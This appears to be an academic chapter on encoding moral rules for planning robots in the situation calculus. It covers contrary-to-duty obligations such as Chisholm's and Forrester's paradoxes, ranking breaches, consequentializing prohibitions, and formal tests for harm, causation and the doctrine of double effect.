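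Kalala and colleagues define compensation as a set of further obligations that come into force when somebody breaks the original one. The agent has compensated for the breach once it has fulfilled all of them. Kalala and colleagues assume that nobody breaks these further obligations, to avoid compensation for failed compensation. For example, if a robot that locks up late must notify the manager, then [unlock(30), lock(70), notify(80)] contains a breach with compensation, and [unlock(30), lock(70)] contains the same breach without it.

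In their formalism, compensation is an action that must happen as soon as it becomes possible. This suits a smart contract, a program that can collect a penalty automatically. It suits a robot less well, because a history in which the robot skips the compensation isn't executable, so the theory can't describe that failure. If notify is instead an ordinary action with its own duty, the plan that notifies and the plan that doesn't both remain candidates. A test that rejects every breach still rejects both, so showing that notifying is better requires a logic for duties that depend on a breach.

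### Can a prohibition become a bad outcome?

A recording fluent seems to make prohibitions unnecessary. Take a ban on lying, and let HasLied record who has told a lie:

HasLied(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = lie(x) ∨ HasLied(x, s)

Like EverInjured, this fluent lets a principle that grades only final states take account of the past. The trick works for every prohibition on single steps. Define a fluent Broke that is false in S₀ and satisfies:

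Broke(do(a, s)) ↔ Forbidden(a, s) ∨ Broke(s)

Then ¬Broke(s) is equivalent to Clean(s), since Broke becomes true with the first forbidden action and stays true.

We must still decide how the outcome should count. Suppose that after the fire an inspector is going to ask five employees whether the alarm worked. It didn't, but each of them intends to say that it did. The robot can prevent these five lies with one of its own, by telling the employees that the inspector already has a recording.

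If each person who has lied adds a penalty of w, the plan [lie(robot)] scores −w and the plan [wait] scores −5w. Utilitarianism therefore permits only the lie, although the prohibition "the robot must not lie" permits only waiting. Increasing w doesn't resolve this conflict, because it widens the gap in favour of lying.

The verdicts agree if the robot's evaluation counts only HasLied(robot). The lie then scores −w and waiting scores 0. But an employee deciding whether to lie would need an evaluation that counts only the employee's own lies, so the agents would no longer share one goodness function.

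Even this restriction is not always enough. Suppose that a fault will make the robot repeat a false announcement five times unless it lies once to a technician, and that we count these announcements as its own lies. Lying to the technician is better under a count of the robot's lies, such as ideal(s), but the two plans are equally bad under the yes-or-no fluent HasLied(robot). The prohibition permits neither plan. If HasLied(robot) is treated as a harm, No New Harm permits both, because the harm is unavoidable. So an encoding by outcomes matches the prohibition only where some candidate plan is free of violations, and a goodness function must also give violations enough weight. Even then, Utilitarianism will reject any violation-free plan that is less than the best, although the prohibition permits it.

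Philosophers use the term "consequentializing" for restating other moral theories in terms of outcomes. James Dreier argued in 1993 that almost any moral theory can be represented as telling agents to bring about the best outcome, as long as what counts as best can vary between agents. He concluded that the important division is between theories that give everyone the same aims and those that give different agents different aims. The two ways of counting HasLied differ in this respect.

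Douglas Portmore goes further and defends a consequentialism of this kind. He finds it hard to believe that it could be wrong to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer. He can keep this idea and still say that one should not lie to prevent five lies by others, because he lets the ranking of outcomes depend on the agent.

Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that if every theory counts as consequentialist, the word has no content. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must use one ranking for all agents and never leave an agent without a permissible option. Counting only HasLied(robot) fails the first condition once several agents have their own duties. A prohibition that rejects both plans in the case of the faulty announcement fails the second. Defenders of consequentializing can answer that the first condition excludes by definition the agent-relative rankings they propose,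 and that theories using those rankings give the right verdicts whether or not we call them consequentialist.

Another objection concerns explanation. Someone who refuses to lie to the employees usually thinks about what she owes them, not about how much worse her lie would make the world. Mark Schroeder has also questioned whether "good relative to an agent" means anything we understand independently of the theory. Portmore answers that we understand what an agent has reason to prefer. A parent has reason to prefer that their own child is saved, without having to claim that this outcome is better from everyone's point of view.

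A plan checker's explanation matters because somebody may have to correct the plan. If a plan fails the test for Clean, the formula identifies the forbidden action and the situation in which the robot would perform it. A final state in which HasLied(robot) is true shows that the robot lied, but not at which step.

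## Encoding what to do when a duty is broken

A robot that locks the door too late should at least notify the manager. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which tells an agent what to do if it breaks another obligation. In standard deontic logic, sets of such obligations that are consistent in ordinary language lead to contradictions.

### Helping a neighbour

Roderick Chisholm described the best-known case in 1963. The version that Claßen and Delgrande use comes to this:

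1. You have a duty to help your neighbour.
2. If you are going to help, you ought to say so.
3. If you are not going to help, you ought not to say that you are.
4. You are not going to help.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With h for helping and t for telling, a natural translation is:

Oh,  O(h → t),  ¬h → O¬t,  ¬h

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from obligations is itself obligatory, so the first two formulas imply Ot. The last two imply O¬t. Since nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden in this logic, the formulas are inconsistent.

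The two conditionals have different forms. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction, but it makes one of Chisholm's sentences follow from another. If we write the second sentence as h → Ot, it follows from ¬h, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true. If we instead write the third as O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from Oh.

We could also give up the axiom that excludes conflicting obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why few people do. A single conflict would still make everything obligatory and everything forbidden. Obligations would also still combine in strange ways. For example, somebody who breaks a promise, and so ought to apologise, would have an obligation to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

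### Gentle murder and an antique vase

In James Forrester's 1984 case, Smith should not murder Jones, but if he does, he should do so gently, and he does murder Jones. Claßen and Delgrande suggest a milder version about a household robot and an expensive old vase. The robot should leave the vase alone, but if moving it is unavoidable, the robot should move it gently.

Let m mean that the robot moves the vase and g that it moves the vase gently. Suppose the robot is obliged not to move the vase (O¬m), is obliged to move it gently if it moves it at all (m → Og), and does move it (m). The last two premises give Og. Since g logically implies m, Og implies Om in standard deontic logic, so the robot is obliged both to move the vase and not to move it.

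Forrester himself started from O(m → g). To derive m → Og, he needed an extra principle, which Robinson (2010), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, calls a principle for adverbial detachment. Without that principle there is no contradiction, but O(m → g) is useless because it already follows from O¬m. So does O(m → ¬g), the obligation that if the robot moves the vase, it does so roughly.

Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, rejects the step from Og to Om. On this view, O applies to imperatives such as "Move the vase gently", and the fact that moving something gently involves moving it doesn't let us derive one imperative from another. However, Joaquin builds on a theory by Hector-Neri Castañeda in which "Go and clean your room" entails "Clean your room". By that standard, "Move the vase gently" would seem to entail "Move the vase", which would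 bring the problem back. Joaquin reports that there is no consensus on the right solution.

### Conditionals between programs

Claßen and Delgrande replace O with conditionals of the form

δ ⇒ γ

which they use for an obligation to do γ once the agent has committed itself to δ. Both δ and γ are programs in GOLOG, a programming language built on the situation calculus that researchers have used to control mobile robots. A GOLOG program can leave choices open. Do(δ, s, s′) means that some execution of δ leads from situation s to situation s′.

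We need only a few constructs to build programs. A single action is a program. If δ₁ and δ₂ are programs, then δ₁; δ₂ means doing δ₁ and then δ₂, and δ₁ + δ₂ means doing one or the other. We write "any" for a free choice of one action.

Claßen and Delgrande then add a way to describe how an action is performed. A planner normally ignores this, because a door ends up closed whether the robot shuts it quietly or slams it. But slamming a door is acceptable in a noisy factory and rude in a library. Each action therefore carries a set of aspects, as in move(vase; {gently}), so the modeller doesn't have to foresee every such detail and give every action an extra argument for it. An action with more aspects is more specific, so move(vase; {}) covers both gentle and rough ways of moving the vase.

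They also need joint and negated programs. The joint program δ₁ × δ₂ allows only what both δ₁ and δ₂ allow. For example, joining (walk + sing) with (sing + talk) leaves only sing. Joining programs does not mean performing two actions at once.

Negation is harder to encode. If refraining from extg meant reaching any situation that extg doesn't lead to, a robot could refrain by returning to an earlier situation, which would be time travel. If we allowed only situations that continue the present history, doing extg and then call would count as refraining from extg, because the history [extg, call] is different from [extg].

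Proposals differ on what it means to refrain from a sequence. John-Jules Meyer proposed in 1988 that an agent can refrain from "δ₁ and then δ₂" either by doing something other than δ₁, or by doing δ₁ and then something other than δ₂. By this definition, somebody who drinks and then takes a taxi has refrained from drinking and then driving. On a rival proposal, the agent must refrain from every part of the sequence, so the same person has not refrained, because they drank.

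In their 2020 paper Claßen and Delgrande avoid the issue by negating only programs that take exactly one action. With ~δ for the negation of δ:

Do(~δ, s, s′) ≝ (∃a). s′ = do(a, s) ∧ ¬Do(δ, s, s′)

The agent refrains from δ by performing a single action that δ doesn't allow.

### Ranking the ways to move a vase

Let m and g now stand for the actions move(vase; {}) and move(vase; {gently}). The two rules are:

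V1: any ⇒ ~m

V2: m ⇒ g

An action complies with a rule δ ⇒ γ if it is not a case of δ or is a case of γ, that is, if the program ~δ + γ allows it. Only actions that leave the vase alone comply with both V1 and V2, so they have the best rank, 0.

To rank the others, we look for rules that apply only when a rule has been broken. Claßen and Delgrande call a rule exceptional if no action can meet its condition and comply with all the rules in the set. V2 is exceptional because its condition is moving the vase, which V1 forbids. V1 is not exceptional because every action meets its condition, including those that comply with both rules. We keep the exceptional rules, discard the rest and check compliance again. With only V2 left, moving the vase gently complies and gets rank 1, but moving it roughly still doesn't comply. V2 is no longer exceptional, so we discard it too. With no rules left, moving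 the vase roughly complies and gets rank 2.

The method comes from research on defeasible rules (rules that allow exceptions). It ranks the three options as we want without anyone assigning them numbers.

### Ranking Chisholm's case

Here the order in time matters, because telling the neighbour comes before helping. Claßen and Delgrande therefore use two more conditionals, ⇒ₐ for what the agent ought to do afterwards and ⇒ᵦ for what it ought to do beforehand:

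C1: any ⇒ₐ help

C2: help ⇒ᵦ tell

C3: ~help ⇒ᵦ ~tell

Only [tell, help] complies with all three. C3 is exceptional, because an agent that doesn't help has already broken C1. The second round therefore uses C3 alone:

| First action | Second action | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| tell | help | 0 |
| something else | help | 1 |
| something else | something else | 1 |
| tell | something else | 2 |

This solves the logical problem. The three rules are consistent, C2 and C3 have the same form, and no rule is redundant, because removing any one changes the ranking. The fourth sentence, that you don't in fact help, has no translation because the method only compares hypothetical courses of action.

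The tie in the middle is less satisfactory, because a robot that has failed to announce itself gains nothing by helping, even though helping was the main duty and announcing a courtesy. Counting broken rules would produce the same tie, since arriving unannounced breaks only C2 and staying away silently breaks only C1. To separate the two plans, the modeller has to rank helping above announcing, but these conditionals provide no way to do that.

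### Prima facie and all things considered

A prima facie obligation is a general moral principle that may conflict with others. An all-things-considered obligation is what an agent ought to do in a particular situation once it has weighed all the principles that apply. In Claßen and Delgrande's system, rules such as V1 and C2 express prima facie obligations, and the ranking determines what the agent ought to do all things considered.

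The formula obl(γ | δ) holds if γ allows all of the best ways of doing δ and nothing else. In the vase example, the robot ought to leave the vase alone (obl(~m | any)), and given that it moves the vase, it ought to do so gently (obl(g | m)). Forrester's contradiction doesn't arise, because "g is obligatory given m" and "the robot does m" don't together imply that g is unconditionally obligatory.

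In Chisholm's case, [tell, help] is obligatory for an agent who can freely choose two actions. If the agent's second action will be something other than helping, it is obligatory not to tell.

Similarly, γ is permitted given δ if everything γ allows is among the best ways of doing δ. Permission to do one thing or another is therefore permission to do either one, as in ordinary speech. Standard deontic logic doesn't guarantee this.

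### Adding up and compiling

To compare longer plans, Claßen and Delgrande add up the ranks along the way. We can apply this to the robot that locks up late. Let late stand for lock(door; {late}), and take the rules any ⇒ₐ ~late and late ⇒ₐ notify. In [unlock, late, notify], the first pair of actions breaks a rule and the second pair doesn't, so the total is 1. In [unlock, late, wait], both pairs break a rule, and the total is 2. Notifying the manager is now better than not notifying, which a ban on all breaches could not show. (The plans must have the same length. If the robot stopped after locking the door, its total would also be 1.)

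Claßen and Delgrande compile the ranking into the definition of bad(a, s), the amount that action a adds to ideal(s), so a planning program doesn't have to carry out the ranking itself. They translate the program for each rank into a formula about a, replacing + with "or", × with "and" and ~ with "not". For the vase, bad(a, s) is 0 if a leaves the vase alone, 1 if a moves it gently and 2 if a moves it roughly.

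Chisholm's case also requires a memory of the previous action. The fluent Did[tell](s) is true if the last action was telling the neighbour, and the axiom becomes:

bad(a, s) = n ↔ (n = 0 ∧ Did[tell](s) ∧ a = help) ∨ (n = 1 ∧ ¬Did[tell](s)) ∨ (n = 2 ∧ Did[tell](s) ∧ a ≠ help)

This axiom mishandles the first action of a plan. Nobody has told anybody anything in S₀, so that action always adds 1 to the total, even if it is tell. The extra 1 doesn't affect comparisons, but even [tell, help] has a nonzero total. C1 also applies again after every action, so a robot that helps its neighbour and then does something else keeps adding to its total. A modeller should make the duty lapse once the robot has fulfilled it.

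Claßen and Delgrande guarantee the compilation only for rules that don't mention fluents, which include all of their examples. The ban on releasing carbon dioxide while anybody is inside mentions a fluent, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although Forbidden(a, s) can express it. Kalala and colleagues write obligations directly in the situation calculus, and they consider it an advantage that their approach needs no compilation. But they don't rank breaches, so they have no counterpart to the order that the compilation produces.

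### Intentions and longer programs

The rules for Chisholm's case require the robot to help immediately after telling the neighbour. If it first fetched its tools, it would count as not having helped. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions* (2021), relax this with a simple notion of intention. They write ♦ₖhelp for a program in which the agent helps at some point within k steps. The rules become:

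any ⇒ ♦ₖhelp

♦ₖhelp ⇒ tell

~♦ₖhelp ⇒ ~tell

With k = 3, the robot may tell the neighbour, fetch its tools and then help, while with k = 2 the ranking is the same as before. Claßen and Delgrande admit that counting actions is a crude way to set a deadline, and suggest using real time or a condition instead, such as mending the neighbour's roof before it rains.

The paper also introduces a new logic, ESGL, which evaluates programs over infinite sequences of actions and states. With ESGL, Claßen and Delgrande can negate whole sequences in Meyer's way and reproduce his deontic logic, in which an action is forbidden if it leads to a violation. Meyer and his colleagues handled Chisholm's case by giving each duty its own violation mark. But they had to specify by hand which combinations of marks were worse than others, and the number of combinations doubles with each new duty.

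The more general negation has the odd result that an agent can carry out a program and its negation at the same time. Suppose the robot must knock, may then call out, and must then open the door. If it does all three, it has followed the program. But it has also refrained from the program, because calling out is optional and the robot did that after knocking instead of opening the door immediately. Claßen and Delgrande point out that Meyer's axioms also permit this, and that excluding it would require a more complicated semantics.

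### From a ranking to a verdict

The 2020 paper ignores preconditions, and this can mislead a robot. Suppose a flood has cut off the neighbour's house. The ranking still puts [tell, help] first, so the robot announces its visit, finds that it can't get there, and ends up with the worst option in the table. In 2021 Claßen and Delgrande replied that nothing is lost by leaving out preconditions, because a program can test a condition before each action. That works if the modeller writes the tests. It is simpler to keep the precondition axioms, discard the plans that aren't executable and rank the rest. The best remaining plans are those in which the robot doesn't announce a visit.

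Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge another difficulty with exceptions that involve no wrongdoing. In their example, one ought not to eat with one's hands, but one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. The ranking handles both rules correctly but also implies that one ought not to eat pizza, because eating pizza is exceptional. They call this "perhaps undesired" and attribute it to using a method designed for reasoning about what is normal.

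In a fire, the same pattern could be deadly. Suppose the robot ought not to use the lift to evacuate people, except that it ought to use it for Ann, who is in a wheelchair. Evacuating Ann by lift gets rank 1, while leaving her behind gets rank 0. A separate duty to rescue everybody doesn't automatically outweigh this ranking, so the modeller has to check every exception for this problem.

Ranks show only how far an action departs from a chain of rules and exceptions, not how serious a wrong is. If we put the rules about the vase and the rules about murder into one set, moving the vase gently and murdering Jones gently both get rank 1, and moving the vase roughly gets rank 2. By rank, the robot would do better to murder Jones gently than to move the vase roughly. A modeller who wants to compare breaches of unrelated duties has to add weights, which raise the same questions about numbers as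 a goodness function.

Finally, a ranking identifies the least bad plan, but we need a cut-off to decide whether a plan is permissible. Suppose the vase blocks the only exit, so the robot must move it to evacuate anybody. If only plans with a total of 0 are permissible, the robot may not rescue the employees. If we consider only plans that get everybody out and permit those with the lowest total, the robot may move the vase gently. But this second rule always permits some plan, so if every candidate contained a murder, it would permit the plan with the gentlest murder.

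A plan checker should therefore distinguish a total of 0 from the lowest total among the candidates. A total of 0 means that the plan breaks no rule (provided that the axioms don't add to the total for the first action, as in Chisholm's case). The lowest total means only that the robot has no better candidate under these rules.

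## Judging whether a plan causes harm or uses it as a means

Pulling the lever and pushing the big man off the footbridge both leave one person dead and five alive. In their models, Lindner and colleagues assign 1 if the one person survives and −1 if he dies, and 5 if the five survive and −5 if they die. Acting therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases, and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. Utilitarianism permits both acts, although many people who accept pulling the lever reject pushing the man.

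The final state can mislead in another way. Suppose that a hitman shoots the man on the side track before the tram reaches him. Anyone who sees only that the man was alive in the initial state and dead in the final one will blame the bystander who pulled the lever. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, use a case like this to argue that machine ethics needs an account of causes. The final state doesn't show whether the bystander killed the man, let him die or used his death to stop the tram.

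The do-no-harm principle forbids causing harm but not allowing it. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids only harm that serves as a means to the agent's goal, and the doctrine of double effect adds further conditions to it. Lindner and colleagues define all three in a planning formalism, so the formulas below are translations into the situation calculus.

### Leaving out actions

Do-no-harm compares how a plan ends with how it would have ended if some of the agent's actions were replaced with an empty action, which has no effects of its own. The plan is permissible if every harmful fact that is true when it ends would still be true whichever actions one replaced.

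Both trolley plans fail because the man survives if the bystander doesn't pull or push. Doing nothing passes because there is no action to leave out, so a bystander who stands still allows five deaths but does not cause them.

The test has to consider leaving out parts of the plan as well as the whole plan. The robot that puts out the fire and then relights it could have avoided the harm, but the test shows this only if we leave out the relighting and keep the rest of the plan.

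In the situation calculus, wait can serve as the empty action. We first define the variants of a history:

Variant(s′, S₀) ↔ s′ = S₀

Variant(s′, do(a, s)) ↔ (∃s″). Variant(s″, s) ∧ (s′ = do(wait, s″) ∨ (Poss(a, s″) ∧ s′ = do(a, s″)))

At each step, a variant either keeps the original action, provided that it is still possible, or has wait in its place. A plan that ends in situation s satisfies do-no-harm if the following is true for every harmful sentence φ:

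φ[s] → (∀s′)(Variant(s′, s) → φ[s′])

If the history also contains events, such as the movements of the tram, the modeller keeps these and replaces only the agent's own actions.

In the burning building, all fifteen plans pass do-no-harm, even if injury, damage and a burning fire all count as harmful. This is because waiting instead would not have avoided any of the harms left at the end of each plan. No New Harm permitted none of the plans, because it doesn't distinguish causing a harm from failing to prevent it. But do-no-harm also permits [call] and even [wait], so, like the safety code for carbon dioxide, it needs an accompanying duty to rescue people.

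### Actions that become impossible

Leaving out one action can make a later one impossible. Suppose the exit is jammed, the plan is [smash, evac], and a broken door counts as harmful. If the robot waits instead of smashing the door, it can't evacuate anybody. If we discarded this variant because evac is no longer possible, we might never find out that smashing the door caused the damage. Under the definition of Variant, wait replaces evac too. The door then stays whole, so the plan fails the test.

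Lindner and colleagues also skip an action that has become impossible, but their rule, as printed, leaves the state unchanged, so an event due at that moment doesn't happen either. For example, a tram would stand still for a step because a bystander had tried to do something impossible. Using wait instead avoids this.

In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) remove actions without replacing them, then drop any later action that is no longer possible. The remaining later actions therefore happen earlier. For example, the plan [call, evac] ends with injured employees. If we remove call, evac becomes the first action and nobody gets hurt, so the call seems to have caused the injuries. If we replace call with wait, the evacuation still comes too late and the employees are still injured.

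Removal shows whether the robot should have evacuated people sooner, and replacement shows whether the call itself did any harm. Replacement is better for separating causing harm from allowing it, because a robot that makes a telephone call while people breathe smoke fails to help them but doesn't hurt them.

### Leaving out effects

Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means by keeping the plan's actions and deleting only their harmful effect. A fact is a means to a goal if the plan reaches the goal but would not reach it if we deleted that fact from the effects of one or more of the plan's actions.

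An example with a lamp and a candle shows why subsets are needed. An agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object in the room becomes visible. Each action lights the room. If we delete this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room and the object remains visible. We have to delete it from both to find that lighting the room was a means to seeing the object.

Always deleting the effect everywhere would not work either. Suppose an agent presses a toggle switch twice, and each time the fact "the switch is pressed" triggers an event that turns the light on or off. The light starts off, goes on, and then goes off again. If we delete both effects, the light is still off at the end, which suggests that pressing the switch made no difference. But if we delete only one, the light is on at the end. The test therefore has to consider different subsets of the actions,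 and the number of subsets doubles with every added action, so long plans take a lot of computation to test.

Deleting an effect is harder in the situation calculus than deleting an action. Effects belong to the successor state axioms, not to the history, and changing an axiom would delete the effect everywhere at once. One solution is to give each action a a muted version, mute(a), which does everything that a does except make the harmful fluent F true:

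F(do(mute(a), s)) ↔ F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s))

G(do(mute(a), s)) ↔ G(do(a, s)), for every other fluent G

The muted action has the same precondition as the original. We can then define Muted(s′, s) like Variant(s′, s), except that each action either stays as it was or gives way to its muted version, and wait appears only where an action has become impossible. If g is a goal fact, F is a means to g in a plan ending in s when this is true:

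g[s] ∧ (∃s′)(Muted(s′, s) ∧ ¬g[s′])

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits a plan if no harmful fact in its final state is a means to any goal fact.

### Double effect and the two trolleys

In the version of Lindner and colleagues, the doctrine of double effect requires a plan to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | met: the value is 0 | not met: the value is −1 |
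| The goal contains something good | met: the five survive | met: the five survive |
| The goal contains nothing bad | met | met |
| No harm is a means to the goal | met | not met |
| The final state has a total above zero | met: 4 | met: 4 |

In the lever case, the tram kills the man on the side track after the lever has diverted it, so the five still survive if his death is deleted. In the footbridge case, the action push has a single effect, which Lindner and colleagues call deadOnTrack. Without this effect, the man is still on the bridge, nothing stops the tram, and the five die. The doctrine therefore permits the lever and forbids the push, and the table gives two independent reasons.

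The other conditions are straightforward to translate. The first has the same form as Clean(s), with an action's value in place of a prohibition, and the last requires goodness(π) > 0. The plan does not appear in the conditions on the goal.

### Is his death the means?

The second reason for forbidding the push depends on how the modeller describes the push. DeadOnTrack combines two facts, that the man is dead and that his body is in the way. Suppose we separate them, so that pushing puts him on the track and the tram then kills him and stops. If we delete his death, his body still blocks the tram and the five survive, so his death is no longer a means. His being on the track is a means, but it is not on the list of harms, so only the negative value of push still counts against the plan.

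Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, in which an agent can always claim to have needed something very close to the harm but not the harm itself. The modeller can respond by counting being pushed in front of a tram as a harm in itself. If that effect is deleted, the five people die, so the plan fails the test again.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, regard pushing as neutral in itself, so they couldn't rely on the value of push. They use the event calculus and look for harmful events instead of harmful facts. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to life. One event prevents another if it removes something the other needs, everything else the other needs is in place, and the other never happens. An action is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents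 another undesirable event.

In the model, the tram's crash into the man both kills him and stops the tram. A harmful event therefore prevents the crash into the five, and the rule forbids the push, regardless of which effect of the first crash prevents the second. Given a choice between the two actions, a solver therefore returns only the switch.

But this approach has the opposite fault. Suppose the robot opens a valve and a pipe bursts, putting out the fire and scalding Ann. The scalding does nothing to put out the fire, so it is a side effect. But the same burst both violates Ann's right to safety and prevents the fire from killing other people, so the rule would forbid opening the valve, as though the robot had used Ann's injury to save them.

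Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord take a third approach in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. They remove every object involved in the harm and check whether the good effect still happens. The five still survive if we remove the man on the side track, but they die if we remove the man on the bridge. This test gives the usual verdicts, whether or not we separate the death of the man on the bridge from his position.

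They warn that the method is less intuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same object. This is a serious problem for a rescue robot. If the robot bruises Ann's arm while carrying her out, deleting Ann also removes her rescue, so the bruise counts as a means and the doctrine forbids the rescue. Deleting only the bruise gives the right answer, since she gets out whether or not her arm is bruised. A modeller is better off deleting facts rather than objects, and choosing carefully which facts to call harmful.

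### A harm that would have happened anyway

Lindner and colleagues show with an abstract example that, under their definitions, a plan can use harm as a means without causing any harm. Here is a concrete case. Smoke is about to injure Ann, and the robot can't reach her in time to save her. The robot throws something at her and injures her a moment earlier, so that a passer-by hears her cry out and rescues everybody else.

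If we leave out the throw, the smoke injures Ann, so she is injured at the end either way and do-no-harm permits the plan. If we keep the throw and delete only the injury, she doesn't cry out while the passer-by is there, and the others die. Her injury is therefore a means to saving them, although under do-no-harm the robot doesn't count as having caused it.

The do-no-harm verdict is wrong because the robot did injure Ann, even though the smoke would have done so later. Philosophers say that the throw pre-empted the smoke. Leaving out the actual cause is not enough to identify it when another cause would then produce the same harm.

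Trying every subset of actions solves this problem only when both causes are actions in the plan. If the robot had also produced the smoke, leaving out both of its actions would have spared Ann, so the plan would have failed the test. But when the second cause is an event or somebody else's action, it remains in every variant of the plan.

Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village that gets its drinking water from a river. A loudspeaker factory starts production, and its wastewater raises pollution to a level the village's treatment plant can't handle. A few hours later, a factory that makes life-saving medicines starts up and doubles the pollution, because its own wastewater plant is broken. Either factory alone would have cut off the village's water. The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so under this test neither factory is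 a cause.

One proposal is to use the NESS test, which comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. By this test, the loudspeaker factory caused the harm, because its pollution cut off the water before the other factory started. If both factories start at the same moment, both are causes. The action language used in this proposal allows simultaneous events, which the basic situation calculus does not.

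It also ignores any effect that was already true. This corrects a weakness in the rules of Berreby and colleagues, who count a fact as a consequence of an event if the event occurs and normally has that effect, and the fact is true afterwards. If the smoke injured Ann first and the robot's throw hit her later, their rules would count her injury as a consequence of the throw too.

### Finding causes in a history

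The situation calculus has its own theories of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular effect in a particular history. Batusov and Soutchanski proposed the first influential one in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (2018). Their direct cause is the action that made the effect true for the last time. If φ was false at the start and is true in s, action a, performed in situation s₀, is the direct cause if do(a, s₀) ⊑ s and:

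¬φ[s₀] ∧ (∀s′)(do(a, s₀) ⊑ s′ ⊑ s → φ[s′])

This definition gives the right result in Ann's case. She was uninjured before the throw and injured from then on, so the throw counts as the cause of her injury, regardless of what the smoke would have done to her.

The cause that matters morally is sometimes indirect. In the lever case, the tram's last movement is the direct cause of the man's death. To trace the death back to the bystander, we have to ask what made that movement possible and what made it deadly. It was deadly because the tram was on the side track, and the tram was there because the bystander had pulled the lever. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) explains that repeating this step uncovers the chain of actions that led to the effect.

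The chain of causes can include too much. Khan and Lespérance restated the definition with a number for each situation to tell repeated actions apart. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) illustrates the restated definition with a power plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired by an engineer, and fails again. The second failure is the direct cause of the system being broken at the end. But a cooling system can fail only if it is working, so the repair is also a cause, and so is the first failure, which made the repair possible. If a moral check assigned blame to everyone in the chain, the engineer would be blamed for repairing the cooling system.

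The result also depends on how the modeller represents inaction. In our first theory of the fire, where harm comes only from actions, the direct cause of the injuries in [call, evac] is call, and the direct cause of the damage in [evac, extg] is evac. Neither action causes the harm in any ordinary sense. If the smoke and the fire are events in the history, smoke is the direct cause of the injuries and burn is the direct cause of the damage. Under both encodings, replacing actions with wait shows that the robot did not cause the harm, but an account of actual cause needs the events.

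Liu and Belle return to a counterfactual definition because they want a simpler one. They define the cause as the shortest opening part of a history after which the effect stays true and without which it would not have come about. Suppose a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the effect is that it holds at least one of them. Picking up C was enough, but if we remove that action, picking up D brings about the same effect, so Liu and Belle count the two actions together as the cause. They concede that some readers will find this counterintuitive. They also prove that their cause always includes everything in Batusov and Soutchanski's chain, though it may include more.

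Khan and colleagues keep the direct cause and use deletion to check their definition of it. They prove that replacing a cause with an empty action need not remove its effect, because another action may then produce it (pre-emption). So they replace the direct cause, then any action that becomes the direct cause in its place, and continue until none remains. In Ann's case, we would replace the throw and then the smoke, after which she is unhurt. They show that, under certain conditions, this process ends with either the effect gone or a history that can no longer be executed. They add that this doesn't prove their definition correct, because a definition that simply named the last action as the cause would also pass.

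Their main subject is gradual change, which matters for harms such as damage that grows while a fire burns. In another power-plant example, a pipe ruptures at 5 seconds, the cooling fails at 15, somebody measures the radiation at 20 and the pipe is repaired at 26. The core starts at −50 degrees. It warms by 35 degrees a second after the rupture and by 100 degrees a second after the cooling fails, so it passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The measurement is the most recent action at that point, but the definition correctly identifies the cooling failure, which started the faster warming, as the cause. Without that failure, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by the time of the repair.

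*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) covers actions with uncertain outcomes, and Karimian, Khan and Lespérance's *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2025) covers several agents acting at once.

A plan checker would probably work best by combining the methods. Replacing actions with `wait` shows whether the agent could have avoided the harm by doing less. If the harm still occurs, the checker should also look for its direct cause, in case the agent caused harm that something else would otherwise have caused later.

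### Where intention enters

Traditional statements of double effect require the agent to intend the good effect and not the bad one. Lindner and colleagues infer the agent's intention from the goal of the planning problem, which must contain something good and nothing bad. Berreby and colleagues argue that using an event as a means amounts to intending it, so they use a single rule for the conditions on intention and means.

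The wording of the goal matters when the modeller infers intentions from it. If the modeller sets no goal, which seemed safest when choosing the set of candidate plans, the goal contains nothing good and double effect forbids every plan. The modeller should therefore state a goal when applying double effect, but not use that goal to rule out candidate plans.

The test for means has a loophole when the stated goal omits some of the plan's benefits. Suppose the stated goal is only to rescue Ann, whom the bystander can reach by the stairs, and on the way he also pushes the man off the bridge, which saves the five. The man's death is not a means to rescuing Ann, so the plan passes the test. But the total, which has to be above zero, still includes the benefit of saving the five, even though the plan achieved it through harm. Only the value of the push itself can then rule the plan out. To close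 the loophole, the test should cover every good fact that contributes to the total.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intention explicitly with the formula **I**(a, t, φ), which means that agent a intends φ at time t. An action complies with the doctrine only if the agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones. In their trolley simulations, the agent's intention to save the people on the track follows from its duty to save them, its belief that it has this duty, and its knowledge of the situation. They describe a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act, but leave it for future work because it is much harder to formalize.

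Govindarajulu and Bringsjord deny that one can always work out intentions from utilities. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but do not intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. They also imagine two self-driving systems with the same utilities and available actions, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. Only the system that has not learned to like killing dogs complies with double effect.

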